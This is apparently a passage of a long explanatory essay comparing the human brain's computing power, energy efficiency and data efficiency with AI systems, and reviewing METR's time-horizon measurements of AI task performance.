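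This would be a strict ceiling if imitating the brain never took more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases, but nobody has proved that. In theory, a machine can carry out very complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. But Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Carlsmith therefore thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to imitate the brain, but says that the method doesn't rule it out.

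### Communication and Carlsmith's conclusions

Processors sit idle if information reaches them too slowly, so a well-designed machine balances computing with communication. If the brain is balanced too, the rate at which it communicates suggests how much computing power it has. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ times per second. It also compared eight supercomputers on a test of how fast they can follow links through a large network, and found that they had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. If the brain has the same ratio, its computing power is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

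Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. This comparison would suggest that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both estimates but did not check them. They add little evidence because they differ by a factor of at least 100 and there is no particular reason for a brain to have the same ratio of computation to communication as a supercomputer.

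Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the experts he consulted may favour low estimates. He also stresses that having enough computing power doesn't provide the software needed to match the brain. In 2018 the supercomputer Summit became the first to pass 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range he estimates from synapses, but the best language models at the time could hardly write a coherent page.

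### Why later estimates differ

Recent papers mostly repeat the same range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) takes 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith to work out how many person-like AI systems the world's chips could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which estimates how much machine thinking the world's energy supply could support, uses 10¹⁶. Sharma explains that estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ because people count different events. Counting signals crossing synapses gives the low end, and including the work of dendrites and slower chemical processes raises the figure. Both papers took their numbers from earlier reviews, so neither is independent evidence.

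In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose that small balls of neurons store information in repeating patterns of impulses. They estimate the brain's computing power in two ways and arrive at up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

One calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by up to 10,000 operations per impulse and up to 2,000 impulses per second, which gives 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. But 2,000 impulses per second is the maximum rate for a neuron that never pauses. At one impulse per second, which is closer to the real average, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10¹⁴, very near Carlsmith's figure.

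The higher number is based on an estimate of the brain's storage capacity. Ma and Guo assume that a pattern of impulses can carry information in differences as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. On that assumption, the brain could store 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes. They then assume it processes all of them every 50 milliseconds. Neurons are much too noisy to time their impulses that precisely.

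Landauer's limit is better evidence against Ma and Guo's figure than for it. They think the limit supports the figure, because the brain would then compute with 79 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency. But Laughlin and colleagues found that the brain uses at least 100,000 times the minimum energy, so it can't be close to perfectly efficient.

### Current chips

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Shiller lists the peak speeds of two newer Nvidia chips. They go faster with less precise numbers, which take fewer bits to store:

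| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | not available | 700 watts |
| B200 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 watts |

The low-precision columns are fair to use because a synapse seems to store only about 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be good enough. The peak speeds assume that half of a network's weights are zero and the chip can skip them, so for most networks the real maximum is half as high. Even so, one B200 exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nvidia's next chip, the R200, reaches about 5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers, according to Sharma.

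Chips fall much further short in memory than in computing speed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One modern chip can easily supply that speed, but the largest chips have only 0.288 terabytes of memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If each neuron needed the same computation and memory, simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and more than a thousand terabytes, or several thousand chips just to hold the data.

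A language model can write with far less computation than this. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Writing 50 tokens per second for one user then requires only 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. When reading, the model can process many tokens at once, so it can do far more operations per second. If it reads 50,000 words in ten seconds, at about two tokens per word, it does 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Neither figure includes anything like controlling a body, but the small amount of computation needed for writing is consistent with Carlsmith's warning that a machine might do the brain's tasks with less computation than the brain.

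### A lifetime of computation

Running an AI system takes much less computation than training it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The natural comparison for training is all the computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns.

Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, with 10²⁴ as the central estimate. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training a model at that limit would take about 100 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years, or about 10 times as much if the brain runs at the equivalent of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

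In practice, a B200 might average about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s during training. At that rate, one chip would need 32 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the person. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do it in less than three hours, and could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

### Energy per operation

People often compare the brain's 20 watts with the 700 watts of an H100 and conclude that the brain is 35 times as efficient. This ignores how much work each of them does. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, tried to correct for that by counting a signal through a synapse as one operation. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 impulses per second, the calculation is

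0.7 × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt

A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. At its peak, a B200 does 4.5 trillion operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, 9 trillion with 8-bit and 18 trillion with 4-bit, all within the brain's range. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used did fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. If current trends continue, within about a decade a multiplication on a chip could take no more energy than a signal through a synapse.

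Chips rarely run at their peak because they have to wait for data, and their data centres also use energy for cooling. Sharma allows for both by assuming one trillion operations per joule in real use, which would make the brain 3.5 to 35 times as efficient as the chips by Olin-Ammentorp's count.

Sharma's comparison gives the brain a much larger advantage, because it divides 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 20 watts and gets 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. But the higher FLOP/s estimates count the many operations a computer would need to imitate each signal, so they measure how hard the brain is to copy rather than how much useful work it does. Olin-Ammentorp's count is fairer for comparing efficiency, though it leaves out what dendrites do between signals.

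### Energy per finished task

A machine that uses more energy per operation can still finish a task with less energy if it needs fewer operations. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes about ten minutes, during which the brain uses 12,000 joules and its synapses pass on at least 4 × 10¹⁶ signals. An ordinary processor needs only a few thousand simple steps and perhaps a hundred-millionth of a joule. The brain uses little energy per operation, but it performs an enormous number of operations for each digit.

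The brain and AI hardware are closer in energy use when producing text. People speak at about 200 words per minute, and the brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute at 20 watts, so Olin-Ammentorp estimates that it uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on H100 or B200 chips used less energy per word. The brain also keeps the body alive and monitors the surroundings while a person talks, but Olin-Ammentorp counts its full energy use because a person can't switch those functions off.

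The models win only because each chip serves many users at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. If it handles a batch of requests together, it reads the parameters once and uses them for every request. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with the formula

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the batch size (the number of requests), k is the energy for reading the parameters, and m is the energy for the arithmetic and other work on one request.

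A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each can be split between two H100s. Each chip can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading its half takes about 15 milliseconds. The pair draws 1,400 watts, so k, the energy needed to read the whole model once, is about 21 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.1 joules. With a single user, the model uses about 21 joules per token, or 42 per word, which is seven times as much as a person. With 100 users sharing each read, it uses about 0.3 joules per token, or 0.6 per word, which is a tenth as much as a person.

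The brain avoids this problem because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to be moved from a separate memory. That suits an animal, which must react quickly and only to its own situation. It would also suit a robot, which can't wait for other robots' requests to arrive before its own is processed.

Energy per word also leaves out how many words a task takes. If a person solves a puzzle in five minutes, using 6,000 joules, and a reasoning model writes 50,000 words before it answers, the model uses less energy only if it averages under 0.12 joules per word. But a person who writes a careful report at 20 words per minute uses 60 joules per word, so a model that gets the report right the first time uses far less energy.

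People's biggest energy advantage over AI is in learning. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, uses about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. That is about 22 million watt-hours, while the largest training runs use billions. A run of one billion watt-hours uses as much energy as raising 45 people to the age of 25. But copying a trained model takes almost no energy, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If 100 million people use a model trained with one billion watt-hours, the training energy is 10 watt-hours per person, about what a brain uses in half an hour.

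### Forecasts based on the brain

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used such estimates to predict when machines would match people. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain's computing power by 2010 and that personal computers would do so by 2030. In 2005, the fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what he thought the brain needed, but no human-level AI followed.

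*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) cites Kurzweil's 2005 estimates of the brain's computing power. He estimated that 10¹⁶ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that emulating each signal in detail would take 1,000 calculations, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to do what the brain does without copying its parts, and he expected general AI by the 2020s or 2030s. His signal count assumed that each synapse can transmit about 200 signals per second, far above the real average.

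Both men knew that a fast computer also needs software, and they had separate arguments for why it would arrive in time. Training offers a way to estimate when the software will arrive because, as Carlsmith explains, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore tried to forecast when developers could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

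In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate as the starting point for how much computation transformative AI would need to run. She then considered several possibilities for how much computation training would take. The lowest was the amount a brain does while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the amount done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the possibilities in between, she extrapolated from how much data neural networks need as they grow. She weighted these possibilities, added forecasts for chip prices, spending and better algorithms, and estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved this date to about 2040.

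Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AI systems use computation so differently from brains that the brain's computing power is almost no guide to how much they need. He compared the approach to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain uses 20 watts. He also argued that how much computation AI needs depends on how well people understand intelligence, so one new idea can make an old estimate useless. The transformer, for example, appeared only in 2017, and nobody could have predicted its efficiency by studying neurons.

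Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were meant to put rough bounds on the date, not to identify it. If training could copy everything evolution did, 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough, however little anyone understands about how intelligence works. This is a fair defence of the upper bound but not of the median, which depends on the weights Cotra gave to the possibilities in between. Those weights rest on much weaker evidence.

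By December 2026, the median of 2050 looks too late. Models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or fewer are already proving famous theorems, with about a quadrillionth of the computation in the evolutionary estimate. Their training computation is much closer to the lifetime estimate, to which Cotra gave little weight. Kurzweil's dates have held up better than Moravec's, even though his count of synaptic signals was at least ten times too high. Yudkowsky was right that the brain's computing power isn't enough to predict a date, since computers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and useful language models took more than another decade. But his stronger claim, that the brain's computing power is almost uninformative, is harder to defend now that AI systems have reached many human abilities with training computation within a few powers of ten of a human lifetime's.

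## How much experience brains and AI systems need to learn

AI systems learn from far more text than people do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, and that reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
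| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Large models in 2026 | 10 trillion or more |

Mordecki gives round figures of 10⁸ to 10⁹ words encountered by a person by adulthood and 10¹³ words or tokens used to train a large model, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76,000 years to read 10¹³ words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the largest training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the ratio may be close to a million.

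### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks. The argument assumes that differences in performance can come only from computation, data or algorithms. Leading AI systems already have at least as much computation and data as a brain, so if people still do a task better, the brain must have better algorithms for it.

The argument no longer applies to much of mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for more than a century. Epoch AI had expected mathematics to be among the first subjects where this happened. It reasoned that natural selection has had the most time to improve old skills that are vital to survival, such as seeing and moving, and too little time to improve abstract reasoning much. It also suggested, as a rough rule, that machines will take over a task sooner if the best people are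 further ahead of the average person with the same training. That gap is large in mathematics, where a top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, and small for a task like crossing a cluttered room, which almost everyone can do.

The argument also holds for physical skills, although AI systems have less of a data advantage there because the internet contains far more text than recordings of robots' movements. Companies have still collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, according to Patel, while an 18-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours.

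Another version of the argument applies even if AI is no worse than people at anything. People and language models can both write fluent English, but people learn to do so from at most a ten-thousandth as many words. If nothing else explains this difference, the brain must learn more from each word.

### Evolution and prior knowledge

Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, since the genome could contain compact rules for growing useful wiring. Some psychologists think infants start with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events, which would greatly reduce what they have to learn.

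People also bring knowledge from childhood to anything they learn later. The forum essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well over a decade seeing and moving. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the pictures in a simple video game but kept its rules. Players finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when objects such as ladders and monsters were disguised. Most of these changes hardly affected a program that learned a similar game by reinforcement learning, because it had started with no knowledge of what the objects were for.

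The experiment shows that people learn quickly partly because they already know a lot, though it can't separate what they inherited from what they learned as children. Patel replies that a trained language model also knows a lot, yet still learns new skills slowly. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. This comparison is fairer because both learners start with prior knowledge, and the person still needs much less practice.

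Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, replied to the essay that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but also blamed the small computers in cars. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each.

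### Sensory experience

The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts bytes instead of words. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

By age four, a child has seen about as much data as all the text on the internet contains, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Yann LeCun therefore wants AI systems to learn from video. His method predicts an abstract description of what will happen next, because nobody could predict every pixel.

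By this count, children learn from at least as much data as language models. But much of what children see is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. There is also no agreed way to convert vision into tokens. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, much less than the largest training sets. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests the total could match or exceed those sets.

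People who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as others, even though Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. The quantity of visual data therefore can't explain how people learn from so little text. But blind people still hear, touch and move, so some physical experience may matter a great deal, perhaps because it gives words something to refer to.

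### The number of connections

Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2023 that language models may have a better learning algorithm than the brain. His reason was that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

Rough figures support Hinton's point about storage. Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, which works out to 0.00001 bits per synapse. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 200,000 times as much. Even if people retain a thousand times more than Landauer thought, the models would still store 200 times as much per connection.

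Hinton and Epoch AI can both be right, because brains and models face different constraints. A person has plenty of synapses but little time to gather experience, while a language model has plenty of text but becomes more expensive to run with every added parameter. Backpropagation may be better at storing a lot of knowledge in a small network, and the brain's learning rule is better at learning from few examples.

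The brain may also need less data because it is so large. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for how a language model's error depends on its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A and B are constants.

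For a given amount of computation, the error is lowest when the parameter term, A/N^0.34, is about 0.82 times the data term, B/D^0.28. Together they are then 1.82 times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. The amount of data needed falls by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain why people need thousands of times less data. The calculation is correct, but Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models that had up to about 16 billion parameters and were mostly trained on each text once. The formula may not hold for a network with 100 trillion connections that can go over its experiences repeatedly.

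### Models trained on a child's amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. One test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

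Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some of these models did about as well on such pairs as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. They did worse than people on a broader set of language tasks, and scored below 60 per cent on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing would score 50.

Learning grammar therefore doesn't require trillions of words. Large models use much of their training text to learn things that no single person knows, so the ratio of 10,000 or more overstates how much extra data they need for any one human ability. Wilcox et al. (2025) likewise conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from about as many words as a person encounters, though not yet in a humanlike way.

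The models still don't match people, even at grammar. Alex Warstadt and colleagues published the English sentence pairs in 2020 and found that individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6 per cent of the time. The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on that track by 6 May was 80.75 per cent.

BabyLM also gives its models some advantages over children. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes through the text, so a model can process a billion words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children. Among the 2025 models trained on 10 million words, the one that did best on language tasks used none. Making the text more childlike had mixed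 effects, and arranging it from simple to complex did not reliably help. Bazin and colleagues take these results as a sign that children and language models learn in importantly different ways. Another possible explanation is that transcripts leave out what makes speech to children useful, such as a parent pointing at a dog and waiting for an answer.

### Reusing what the brain has already learned

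A learner needs less data for a new task if it can reuse parts of old ones. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two monkeys at Princeton did this. The monkeys saw a shape that blended a "bunny" and a "tee", in a colour between red and green. They answered by looking toward one of the four corners of the screen.

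| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The task changed once a monkey got at least 70 per cent of its answers right, and the monkey had to work out the new task from which answers earned juice.

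The researchers recorded from 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and about 600 elsewhere. They trained a classifier to identify the colour category from prefrontal activity during C2, then applied it to C1. It still worked even though the eye movements were different, so it must have been detecting colour rather than movement. A classifier trained to identify the response direction in S1 also worked in C1. The brain was therefore reusing patterns of neural activity. When C1 came after S1, the colour signal grew stronger as the monkeys worked out the task, while the shape signal faded.

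The monkeys had practised these tasks for months, so the experiment doesn't show that reuse helps them learn a new task quickly. Tafazoli and colleagues say this needs further study. *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, in The Transmitter, describes a more recent experiment that comes closer to testing this. Two monkeys learned to draw simple symbols, and researchers looked for the neural basis of combining learned parts in new ways.

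Artificial networks also reuse what they have learned. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes work in which a network that had trained on related tasks reused its learned patterns on a new one, while a network without that training struggled. Since both brains and artificial networks reuse patterns, any advantage brains have here must come from how well they do it.

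### Why networks forget

Shared parts also cause interference, because a change that helps one task can harm another. Suppose a unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It has learned task A, in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. In task B, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training only on B raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ is multiplied by 0. The unit now gets B right, but it outputs 4 for A instead of 2.

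Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but the training program doesn't find them because training no longer includes A, so the unit loses its earlier skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a network that learned to add 1 to other numbers, then lost much of that ability while learning to add 2.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this can even improve performance on the new task. The brain may do something similar during sleep, when the hippocampus, which helps form memories, replays patterns from recent experience. The brain also suppresses signals that don't matter to the current task. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that this may shield old skills from new learning, because synapses change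 mainly when they are active.

Engineers can also limit which parameters change. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model that had a large set of memory slots, updating only the slots most specific to those facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they updated all the parameters.

### Learning within a prompt

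A language model can also learn without changing any parameters. If a user explains that "3 # 4" means 3 × 4 + 1 and asks for 5 # 2, the model can answer 11, although it has probably never seen this notation. Attention lets it use the earlier part of the prompt when it processes the later part.

Researchers understand one simple mechanism for this, the induction head. This part of the network finds an earlier appearance of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If an unusual surname followed "Dr" at the start of a letter, for example, the induction head makes that surname more likely after the next "Dr". Induction heads, and the quick learning they allow, appear only after a model has trained on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Charpentier and colleagues mention this when explaining why BabyLM models can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt.

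What a model learns this way lasts only as long as the text stays in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A window of a million tokens holds about as many words as a person hears and reads in two or three weeks. Software can save notes for later conversations. These notes work well for facts and instructions but help less with skills that take practice.

Some researchers are trying to move what a model learns from a prompt into its parameters. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher had a worked example in its prompt, and training adjusted the student's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is one of the more encouraging results on continual learning, though a person accumulates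 thousands of skills over decades.

### Whether AI systems are becoming more data-efficient

No long series of measurements compares people and AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. BabyLM comes closest, but its tests and rules have changed. In the 2025 challenge's 100-million-word track, no new entry had a higher overall average than the best baseline, which used the design that won in 2024.

Progress is easier to measure in video games. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games from up to 200 million frames per game. In 2021 EfficientZero reached similar scores with two hours of play per game, about 1/500 as much data. It learned a model of each game, used the model to plan ahead, and reused old experience. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, scores higher than the human reference players on average, though it does badly at some games that require long exploration.

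Byrnes doubts that this is a fair comparison with people, because the program also trains on imagined and repeated games. When people replay something in their heads, they mostly stop taking in new information, so their waking hours already include the time they spend imagining. Needing less real experience is still valuable when data is scarce, but the program uses more computation to achieve this.

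For language models, researchers usually measure data efficiency against a standard training method. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses this formula for the standard method's error with unlimited computation:

L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

D is the amount of training data. To rate a new method, researchers calculate how much data the standard method would need to reach the same error. Because the exponent is so small, the standard method needs much more data to match even a modest improvement. It needs about 58 per cent more data to reduce the part of the error above 1.89 by 10 per cent, and 20 times as much data to halve it.

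Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved a copy every two passes through the data, trained later copies partly to match the predictions of earlier ones, and combined the copies' predictions. With 960 passes in total, the combined model did as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. A strong existing method had already achieved a factor of ten. Counting repeats, the new method processed 96 billion tokens to match what a standard model would learn from 1.3 billion.

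Even this model answered only 49 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, and guessing would get about 25 per cent. A factor of 13 is also small compared with the factor of 10,000 or more between people and large models, and it may not carry over to models that already train on trillions of tokens. Patel doubts that the largest models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks that most of their improvement has come from more and better data. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency don't settle this, because they usually measure savings in computation. Large models now train on at least 20 times as much text as GPT-3 did in 2020, while children hear about as many words as before.

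## How far AI performance still falls short of people

A system that learns inefficiently can still do a task well, so researchers measure the performance gap separately from the efficiency gap. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But a score of 60 per cent is little help in judging what work a model could take over, and once several models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them.

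METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run at thirty times its original speed.

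METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. METR then ran each AI system about eight times on each task. Software scored the attempts, and the researchers counted each one as a success or a failure.

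Next, they fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so doubling a task's length always divides the odds of success by the same number.

The last step is to find where the curve crosses 50 per cent. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is ½ for any value of β. The fitted value of h is therefore the 50 per cent time horizon.

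The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a two-hour 50 per cent horizon would complete 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of ten-hour tasks.

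METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work on its own, and that AI systems typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Success rates also vary among tasks near a system's horizon, rather than all being about 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

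A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for most automation. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than the logistic, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate then halves with every additional h of task length, and its 99 per cent horizon is about 1/70 of its 50 per cent horizon. The logistic curve with a β of 0.86 gives about 1/200. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, Ord's curve predicts 99 per cent success at tasks of about 35 minutes, and the logistic curve predicts it at tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

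### How the estimates have changed

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months over that period. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228 and gave shorter doubling times for recent years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months and reported that the leading models completed tasks about a working week long.

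| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

These estimates can't simply be read as a series, because they use different periods and different tasks. On the old task set, METR had already found doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so growth sped up even when the tasks stayed the same. But changing the tasks alone shortened the 165-day figure to 131 days. The November figure is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January, so it is not evidence of a further speed-up.

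The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 to just over 12 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks with much longer estimated times. METR would have to pay several professionals for a week each to time one such task properly.

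*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also half as long, but the rate of growth stays the same.

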